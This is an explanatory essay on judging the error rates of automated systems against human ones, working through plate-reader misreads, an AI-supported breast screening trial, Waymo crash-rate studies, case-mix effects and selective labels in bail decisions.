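Suppose police cameras read 1,000,000 number plates, of which 100 belong to stolen cars. The system correctly flags 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

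| | Car is stolen | Car is not stolen |
|---|---|---|
| System alerts the police | 95 (right) | 1,000 (false positives) |
| System does not alert the police | 5 (false negatives) | 998,900 (right) |

The system makes 1,005 errors in a million readings, so it is 99.9% accurate. Yet 1,000 of its 1,095 alerts, or about 91%, are false. A system that never alerted the police would make only 100 errors and be 99.99% accurate.

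The 0.1% and the 91% describe the same 1,000 false positives. The first is their share of all the cars that are not stolen, and the second is their share of all alerts. The second is so much larger because there are 9,999 other cars for every stolen one, and even a tiny share of those outnumbers the stolen cars. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of targets that the system catches and f the share of everything else that it wrongly flags, then:

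share of alerts that are right = (b × s)/(b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Changing the base rate while leaving the system alone has a dramatic effect:

| Stolen cars per 1,000,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |

A manufacturer who tests a camera on a sample with many stolen cars will therefore see a much smaller share of false alerts than the police will on the street. Catching the last five stolen cars would hardly help, because 1,000 of 1,100 alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 of the cars that aren't stolen.

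The cameras can still be useful. Compared with a system that never alerts, they prevent 95 misses but produce 1,000 false alerts. They do more good than harm if missing a stolen car is more than about ten and a half times as bad as a false alert. That is probably the case if a dispatcher can dismiss a false alert in a minute, but probably not if every alert leads armed officers to stop a car.

A 9% chance that a car is stolen can therefore justify a look at the photograph without justifying a stop. If a dispatcher passes on all the correct alerts and rejects 99% of the false ones, 95 correct alerts and 10 false ones remain, and each of these cars has about a 90% chance of being stolen. This works only if the dispatcher doesn't repeat the camera's mistakes, and a person could misread the same blurred image that the software misread.

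### The plate readers in Roseville

Roseville, California, uses number-plate cameras from Flock Safety. Software reads each passing plate and issues an alert if it matches one on a hot list, a police database of plates linked to stolen cars, felony warrants and other serious crimes. By the Roseville Police Department's count, 1,011 of 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles (71%) were misreads and the other 416 were correct. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to the Californian news site Davis Vanguard.

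Flock claims that under optimal conditions its cameras read more than 96% of plate characters correctly. Davis Vanguard reports that Flock described Roseville's installation as unusual. The city had its cameras photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid capturing drivers' faces. Flock also said that the hardware was older and the cameras were higher and farther from traffic than it recommends.

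That reply may well explain why Roseville did worse than other cities. But a figure for characters would give the police little idea of what to expect even if the cameras stood exactly where Flock wanted them. The standard Californian car plate has seven characters, and a single wrong one makes it a different plate. If each character has a 96% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plate is right is:

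0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75

So the camera would misread about a quarter of plates. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because dirt or glare can spoil several characters at once. The share of plates read entirely correctly could range from 72%, if every misread plate had just one wrong character, to 96%, if all the wrong characters fell on the same few plates. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* notes that Flock has claimed accuracy from 93% to 99% at various times, which makes it more important to ask whether the percentage refers to characters or plates.

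A camera can misread 25% of plates while 71% of its alerts are wrong, because the first figure is a share of all plates and the second is a share of alerts. Most misreads never produce an alert, because the wrong number doesn't match anything on the hot list. Suppose 1,000,000 cars pass and 100 are wanted. The camera reads 75 of the wanted plates correctly, which gives 75 correct alerts, and misreads about 250,000 of the other plates. If roughly one in 1,400 of those misreads matches a wanted plate, there are about 182 false alerts, and 71% of all the alerts are wrong.

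One camera could then have all of these figures at once:

| What the percentage is a share of | Share that is right |
|---|---|
| Characters | 96% |
| Whole plates | 75% |
| Alerts | 29% |
| Decisions whether to alert, over all passing cars | 99.98% |

The number of wanted cars and the one-in-1,400 figure are invented, and other combinations would give the same 71%. The example shows only that Flock's figure and Roseville's can both be true. Jalopnik reported in its headline that the cameras get plates right only 29% of the time, which confuses alerts with plates. Davis Vanguard correctly distinguishes the two.

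The hypothetical camera also misses 25 of the 100 wanted cars, and the 71% doesn't measure misses. Roseville's police recorded some misses, including vehicles they were looking for after mailbox burglaries and a break-in at a delicatessen. Flock says performance has improved a great deal since 2024, but the police have too little data from 2025 and 2026 to confirm this. In April 2025, a supervisor told the company that 16 of the previous week's 17 flagged plates were wrong.

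The harm from the misreads depended on what the police did next. In Roseville, a dispatcher has to compare the photograph with the listed plate and ask the agency that listed it whether it still wants the car. Officers must then find the car and read the plate themselves before they stop it. The department reports that no misread led to a stop or an arrest. If so, the 1,011 misreads mostly wasted staff time, although one driver's car triggered false alerts at least six times. With 29% of alerts correct, checking them all is worthwhile as long as the burden of a wasted check is less than about 40% of the benefit of a useful one. This seems likely, since a useful check may lead to a stolen car.

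The same kind of misread can do far more damage when officers act on it. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), an American advocacy group's collection of such cases, describes how a Flock camera misread an SUV's plate in Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, and officers detained a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. The Institute for Justice selects cases in which things went wrong, so its list can't be used to estimate how often they do. The list does show that the harm from a false positive can range from a wasted minute of a dispatcher's time to people being held at gunpoint. If a stop turned fatal, the harm could outweigh the benefit of recovering a great many cars.

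### Correct readings and outdated records in Los Angeles

A perfect camera would still produce false alerts if the hot list was wrong. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined automated licence plate reader (ALPR) alerts from August and September 2025. In 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles.

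The Inspector General points to records that nobody had updated. A plate can stay on a hot list after the police have recovered the car, because the agency that entered the plate in the state database also has to remove it. Once the owner has the car back, officers could treat them as the thief, and better character recognition would not prevent this.

The alert also doesn't immediately show why the plate is listed, so officers often approach with great caution. In what the department calls a high-risk stop, they summon backup and air support and order the occupants out of the car. They used those tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests. The Inspector General has no matching figure for the 161 alerts and didn't establish how many of them led to stops. The 404 Media headline *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People Because License Plate Readers Flagged Their* therefore goes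 further than the audit.

Press coverage also got the rate and the company wrong. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* reported an error rate of 32.3% and attributed it to Flock's cameras. The alerts in question came from cameras inside police cars, made by a different company, Axon. The 32.3% appears to be 161 divided by 498, the sum of the 161 mistaken alerts and the 337 recoveries. Other denominators give very different results:

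| The 161 mistaken alerts as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| Mistaken alerts plus recoveries (498) | 32.3% |
| Distinct plates that triggered an alert (5,911) | 2.7% |
| All plate readings (210,568,103) | about 1 in 1.3 million |

The last figure makes the system look better than it was, because the 210 million readings include those from other cameras, whose outcomes nobody recorded. The first may make it look worse than it was, because it leaves out 4,575 alerts for which officers confirmed the plate but recorded no action. Nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen. The Inspector General warns that the data are incomplete and not fully accurate, and recommends that the police start properly documenting the stops that alerts lead to.

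The first denominator still comes closest to being useful for deciding whether to stop cars. If it were representative, about 68% of the cars that officers followed up would be stolen. Stopping them would be worthwhile if stopping an innocent driver was less than about twice as bad as letting a stolen car go. How bad a stop is for an innocent driver depends heavily on how officers carry it out, so gentler tactics could improve the system's results without changing its error rate.

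### A trial that measured both kinds of error

Neither city's figures show what share of wanted cars the cameras missed. Breast screening programmes can better estimate their misses, because a missed cancer usually comes to light later. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that compared screening with and without AI. The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and a computer randomly assigned each woman to one of the two procedures.

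In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the normal practice in Europe. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on riskier scans, but radiologists were to look at the marks only after reading the scan without them. They were to recall any woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The software never recalled or cleared anyone by itself.

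Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, added the count of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. Together the two papers give these results:

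| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalls that found no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
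| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

About 70% of the recalls in the AI group were false alarms, almost the same proportion as Roseville's misreads. In the control group it was about 74%. Screening programmes accept this because cancer is rare among the women they examine, and because the extra tests that follow a recall are a tolerable burden if they help find a cancer early. A 70% share of false alerts therefore does not prove that a detection system is bad.

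AI-supported reading detected 76 more cancers with only seven more false positives, so it performed better than the comparison group under any plausible way a screening programme might weigh missed cancers against false positives. It also needed 44% fewer readings. The imaginary machine, by contrast, reduced its total errors only by missing more cancers. An organisation that can show that one kind of error fell while the other stayed about the same doesn't need to argue that all errors are equally harmful.

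The rise in detection is too large to put down to chance, but the fall in interval cancers could be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial established "non-inferiority", meaning that it ruled out a 20% rise in the interval cancer rate, the largest its designers had decided beforehand to accept. The choice of 20% is another value judgement, about how much risk of missed cancer is acceptable in return for a lighter workload. Gommers, quoted in AJMC's *Change is Coming*, has suggested that the time saved could shorten patients' waits.

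The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused any illness, in which case the women received treatment they did not need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it raises the sensitivity figure even though it harms patients.

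Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think overdiagnosis does not explain most of the gain. The AI group had 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of real clinical benefit. That seems more likely, but many cancers that never cause trouble would also be small and not have spread. Only longer follow-up could distinguish real benefit from overdiagnosis.

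Researchers cannot count new errors in a randomised trial either, because each woman goes through only one procedure. Only one radiologist read the scans of some of the roughly 82 women in the AI group who had interval cancers, and nobody can say how many of those cancers a second radiologist would have caught. The trial also tested one version of one program, on one manufacturer's mammography machines, with 16 radiologists, most of them highly experienced.

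MASAI offers only limited support for full automation because radiologists still read every scan. Of the 61,248 readings in the AI group, about 53,000 were first readings. The software had already removed most of the second readings, so reducing the number of readings much further would mean clearing some women's scans without a radiologist, which the trial did not test.

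## A fair human baseline, worked through on driverless cars

Random assignment gave both groups in the Swedish screening trial similar patients, and the same rules defined a missed cancer in each. Studies of driverless cars have neither advantage. The cars go only where their operator allows, and for years American regulators made operators report minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report. Researchers have to correct for these differences before comparing driverless cars with human drivers, and the corrections can change which looks safer.

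Driving has no obvious unit of decision, so the error rate here is crashes per million miles. It usually counts every crash a vehicle is involved in, whoever caused it. If someone runs into a car waiting at a red light, the crash goes on the waiting car's record too, whether a person or a machine was driving.

### What has to match

A fair comparison must count crashes the same way for human drivers and driverless cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. An operator's records count crashed vehicles, because usually only one of the cars belongs to its fleet. Waymo, the robotaxi company, warns that comparing its rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make people look much safer than they are. In 2022, American drivers had about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

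The same definition can also measure different things for automated cars and human drivers. A tow usually suggests a serious crash, but operators of automated cars recover any car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light knock. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 federal reports in which a truck towed only the automated car, and 159 in which one towed the other vehicle. Damage probably doesn't explain the difference, since the automated car was more often the one standing still when the other hit it. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers, but no serious reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

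Reporting rules differed even more. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required operators to report crashes of automated cars, and until June 2025 that included almost any physical contact. An ordinary driver typically has to tell the police only about crashes that cause an injury or more than $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. By one estimate, more than half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported to the police, including about a third of those that injured someone. NHTSA wanted the operators' reports mainly to find defects. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using records like these to compare safety, which they were never designed to support.

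Crash counts also need to be divided by exposure, normally miles driven, or a growing fleet will seem to be getting more dangerous. The miles being compared should come from similar places and conditions. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* describes a matched study in which automated cars generally had fewer accidents than human drivers, but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as many in turns. As Jang points out, the study mixed automated driving with systems that only assist a driver, so it is weak evidence about driverless taxis. It is still a good reason to check when and where a fleet drove before trusting its average.

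### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, tried to correct for these differences in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study released in July 2026. The study began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because operators filed updates and two companies sometimes reported the same crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

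They then dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also dropped two with no usable description, which left 736 crashes.

The hardest step was deciding which of the 736 crashes would have appeared in police records if a person had been driving. Teoh and colleagues read the operator's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They always counted crashes that set off an airbag, but a crash in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene probably did not count. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the crashes without agreement. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, 22% of the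 total.

Only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a rate. It had 89 of the 159 remaining crashes, and in 64 of those the car was driving without a human driver. Waymo's cars had covered 49.957 million miles that way, so the rate was:

64/49.957 ≈ 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Both counts exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

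The result depends heavily on the judgement about police reports. The 736 crashes included 372 involving driverless Waymo cars, and the paper's counts allow three different comparisons with the human rate of 4.06:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Those judged "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
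| Those judged "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is the wrong comparison because it counts every bump a Waymo car had but only the human crashes that reached the police. As a result, dividing the federal reports by Waymo's mileage makes its cars seem to crash nearly twice as often as people do.

Teoh and colleagues admit their coding is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would need about 203 crashes to match the human rate, so 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they rejected (45%) would have to belong in the count. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes they rejected have some police involvement mentioned in the federal data. Adding 16% of Waymo's 308 would bring its total to about 113, still 44% below the human rate.

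Jang repeated the exercise with a language model instead of human readers and classified 26.8% of the crashes as reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 61% below the human one. But both the model and the IIHS researchers relied on the operators' descriptions, which can leave things out. In 18 of 241 reports that recorded an injury in a separate field, Jang's model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police because the description didn't mention the injury.

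### Results by city

The advantage varied a good deal between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin's figure rests on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate, and with one more it would have been about 55% higher. (The press statement, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts the difference at 4%, which is a matter of rounding.)

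Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for time of day, because the official figures for human mileage don't record it. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may drive worse at night, or they may do more of their driving then, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many miles each group drove after dark. The study didn't adjust for vehicle type either, but that probably matters less, because passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban driving.

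The advantage also depended on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, though that figure comes from only two crashes. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Waymo's cars had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, but there were only three.

None of this can be extended to other companies. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 50 of the 159 crashes, but without full mileage figures nobody can say whether its cars were safer than human drivers. It stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) notes that a human driver would probably have stopped, but the car rolled another 20 feet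 to the kerb.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. It focuses on crashes that injured someone. Waymo reports 0.67 of these per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer.

The two studies handle unreported crashes in opposite ways. IIHS removed the Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported. Waymo keeps all its injury crashes and raises the human figure, on the assumption that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. If R is the reported rate and u is the unreported share, then:

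true rate = R/(1 − u)

With u at 0.32, the correction raises the human rate by about 47%. Without it, Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 would be about 2.56, and its advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ in the cities where it operates.

For injury crashes, the results of the two studies look almost identical:

| | IIHS | Waymo |
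|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |

The two sets of figures agree less closely than they appear to. Waymo's rates for both its own cars and human drivers are about two and a half times as high as those from IIHS, partly because Waymo counts minor injuries that IIHS would have left out and adds an estimate of unreported ones to the human total. The comparison least favourable to Waymo sets its rate of 0.67 against the IIHS human rate of 1.49. This mixes two definitions, but it still puts Waymo 55% below human drivers.

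The two benchmarks are much further apart in San Francisco. IIHS estimates that human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining gap is probably geographic, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's advantage in the city is 76% on one benchmark and 90% on the other.

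Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count were empty. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human crashes cause an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed were 82% less common than for human drivers. This is probably the best single figure on Waymo's pages, because it doesn't need correcting for unreported crashes either.

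Neither comparison counts dangerous driving that does not end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to compare death rates meaningfully.

### What nobody has checked

Because IIHS and Waymo corrected for reporting in opposite ways and both found a large advantage, neither correction is likely to have created it. But both studies use crash reports filed by Waymo and mileage figures from Waymo. IIHS took its mileage from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which says that the company provided the figures through a public website. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with people who wrote Waymo's studies on a checklist of good practice for this kind of research, so the two teams are likely to share some assumptions.

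A small error in the mileage would hardly matter. Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles, less than a third of what the company reported. Nothing suggests an error of that size. Still, no national rule requires operators to report mileage, and a regulator deciding whether to license a fleet shouldn't have to take the company's mileage figure on trust. Teoh and colleagues want every company to file standard mileage reports by month and location.

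Jang used a method that doesn't require mileage data. The car in front in a rear-end crash is often there by chance, so the number of times a group of cars is hit from behind roughly indicates how much that group drives. Dividing the number of times those cars rear-end others by the number of times they are rear-ended therefore measures how often they cause such crashes relative to how much they drive. The ratio is 1 for human drivers and was 0.12 for driverless cars. Differences in how the two companies record driverless operation hardly changed it. Without the dominant operator it was 0.14, but the uncertainty range was then 0 to 0.45.

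The measure would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and so got hit more often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that in 48 of 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, so sudden braking probably didn't cause them. Jang's result supports the claim that these cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but it cannot confirm the 68% figure for all crashes.

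Insurance claims provide another check, since people who want compensation have a reason to report a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo, and the study presumably relied on Waymo's mileage figures too.

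### Which human driver to use

Both IIHS and Waymo compare the cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to this in its headline. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are now. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but say that crashing less often than the average person doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

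A sober, attentive driver would be a harder test. Waymo uses such a driver as a standard in simulated conflicts, but says it can't work out a matching crash rate for real roads because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. An invented example shows what is missing. If impaired and distracted driving accounted for 10% of miles and 40% of crashes, the rate for everybody else would be:

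4.06 × 0.6/0.9 ≈ 2.71 crashes per million miles

Waymo's 1.28 would then be 53% lower instead of 68%. That 10% of driving would have to account for about 72% of all crashes for the advantage to disappear. Careful drivers also get hit by careless ones, so their crash rate can't fall to zero.

More is known about drivers with modern assistance, such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of recent cars, many of which have these systems. Compared with all drivers, it had 88% and 92% fewer, which implies that recent cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer bodily-injury claims than average. Recent cars are a better baseline if the alternative to robotaxis is to replace old cars sooner, but using them as the baseline makes little difference to the result.

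If robotaxis mainly replace taxis, professional drivers are the relevant comparison. The campaign group Open Plans made that argument in July 2026 in *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report with researchers at Hunter College. The report claimed that New York's for-hire vehicles had serious or fatal crashes 14 times less often than the city's average vehicle. The researchers calculated that Waymo's national rate of such crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet. According to Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026), the calculation used three Waymo crashes and 16 by for-hire vehicles, which had driven far more miles.

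Waymo questioned the definition of a serious injury and the comparison of its record in other cities with that of drivers in New York. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, looked up one of the three crashes. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars. The collision killed a person in one of those cars, which bumped the Waymo. Without this crash, Waymo's rate would have equalled the for-hire drivers'. It would be unfair to exclude it while counting crashes that New York's for-hire drivers did not cause, but a difference that disappears when one crash is removed is not strong evidence.

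The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Their claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer concerns the same kind of crash and also needs checking. The argument about the baseline does not depend on those numbers, and it is a good one, because someone choosing between a robotaxi and an Uber has little reason to care how drunk drivers perform. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as a baseline when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator. Far more miles are available now, and regulators could ask ride-hailing companies for the crash and mileage data needed to repeat the comparison.

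### When people get the harder cases

Even with the right human and the same definition of a crash, a machine can look better because it does the easier work. Imagine a city in which driverless cars mostly use quiet streets and people do most of the driving on busy ones:

| | Driverless cars | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 90 crashes in 45 million miles (2.0 per million) | 15 crashes in 10 million miles (1.5 per million) |
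| Busy streets | 45 crashes in 5 million miles (9.0 per million) | 320 crashes in 40 million miles (8.0 per million) |
| All streets | 135 crashes in 50 million miles (2.7 per million) | 335 crashes in 50 million miles (6.7 per million) |

The driverless cars' overall crash rate is 60% lower than the human drivers', but their rate is higher on both kinds of street. If driverless cars did all the city's driving, crashes would rise from 470 to 515.

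The remedy is to ask how many crashes people would have had on the machine's own mix of streets. If m_i is the number of miles (in millions) the machine drives in condition i, and h_i is the human crash rate per million miles there, then:

expected human crashes = m_1 × h_1 + m_2 × h_2 + …

Here that gives 45 × 1.5 + 5 × 8.0, or about 108 crashes. The machine had 135, so on equal terms its rate is about 26% higher than the human rate.

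The same calculation works with the IIHS figures if each city is treated as a condition. At human rates, Waymo's miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer and almost the same as the published 68%, so the mix of cities did not create the advantage. Waymo's own study adjusts for much smaller areas within each city, which can favour the company because crash rates tend to be higher in dense districts. The 35% reduction that IIHS found in San Francisco may be too low, because its human baseline included many suburban drivers. Neither study can adjust for conditions that the human mileage data do not record, such as the time of day.

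Case mix is a bigger problem when the machine chooses which cases to leave to people. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, studied classifiers that may decline to decide. Such a classifier can make few errors just by seldom deciding, so Rava and Gang count errors as a share of only the cases it decides. On American data about whether defendants reoffend, they set a limit of 25% for each of the two kinds of error. A classifier that had to label everybody met the limit for one kind but went well above it for the other. When their classifier could leave uncertain cases undecided, both error rates were typically below 25%.

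That is a sensible way to run a system if somebody else can handle the undecided cases. But the system's error rate applies only to the cases it accepted, and the people who take over the rest will look worse than they are. An organisation that later wants to automate those cases too will have to let the system attempt some to find out how well it does on them.

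## Comparing decisions when the right answer is never seen

A crash can be counted whether a person or a machine was driving, even if some human crashes go unreported. With many other decisions, some of the errors can't be observed. For example, an American judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. A release can turn out to be a mistake if the defendant fails to return to court, but if the judge chooses jail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done at home.

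Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. A label is the recorded outcome for a case, and here labels exist only for cases that a past decision allowed to go ahead. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but it can't identify its false positives, the applicants it refused who would have repaid. Bail decisions have the same gap, because no one learns which jailed defendants would have caused no trouble if released. In fraud detection, the false negatives are hidden instead. Investigators look into the claims that a system flags and learn which alerts were false, but a fraud that the system never flagged may never be discovered.

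D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

### Why the data may give only a range

Suppose a court's judges hear 1,000 cases and release 800 defendants, 120 of whom miss their court date. The judges made 120 mistaken releases and between 0 and 200 mistaken detentions, so their error rate is between 12% and 32% of all decisions.

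Now suppose a machine would also release 800 of the 1,000, but not quite the same 800:

| | Defendants | Number who missed court, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and machine both release | 700 | 80 |
| Judges release, machine detains | 100 | 40 |
| Judges detain, machine releases | 100 | unknown (*u*) |
| Judges and machine both detain | 100 | unknown |

Under the machine, 80 + *u* defendants would miss court, compared with 120 under the judges. Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 100, the machine might prevent as many as 40 missed court dates or cause as many as 60 more. The last row doesn't affect the comparison, because those defendants go to jail either way. The machine does better if *u* is below 40, that is, if the people it would free are less likely to miss court than the people it would jail in their place.

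To get a single figure, an analyst has to assume something about *u*. Analysts usually assume that the judges knew nothing useful beyond what is on file, so the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same records. If 15% of those released defendants missed court, *u* is 15 and the machine cuts missed court dates from 120 to 95, or 21%. But the judges may have had good reasons for jailing these people. If some had talked about leaving the state and others had no address, *u* might be 50, and the machine would do worse than the judges.

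In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) work out what can be learned about an algorithm's losses under different assumptions about why some outcomes are missing. Under the usual assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random", the data can yield a single figure for the losses. If nothing is known about why the outcomes are missing, the data yield only a set of possible losses, however many cases there are.

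A range does not always prevent a verdict. For one common way of measuring accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues show that the data can sometimes rule out the existing rule as the best available. They can then construct another rule that is more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. A simple way to be sure of an improvement in accuracy is to change only decisions whose outcomes are on record. If more than half of some group of released defendants missed court, jailing that whole group would reduce the error count regardless of what anybody else would have done. (That counts a needless detention and a missed court date as equally bad, which many people would dispute.)

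A bank can narrow the range by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. A court could hardly release a random sample of people its judges think are dangerous, so researchers have looked for natural experiments in the way courts already work.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, and tested it on cases not used in training.

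The algorithm predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the riskiest 1% of defendants. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court, so the prediction was roughly right for those defendants. The judges might have known the risk and thought jail too harsh, so these figures alone don't show that they misjudged it.

To separate the two explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who differed in how many people they released. Cases go mostly to whichever judge is on duty, so within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges saw much the same mix of defendants. If strict judges simply tolerated less risk, the extra people they jailed should have been the riskiest of those lenient judges released.

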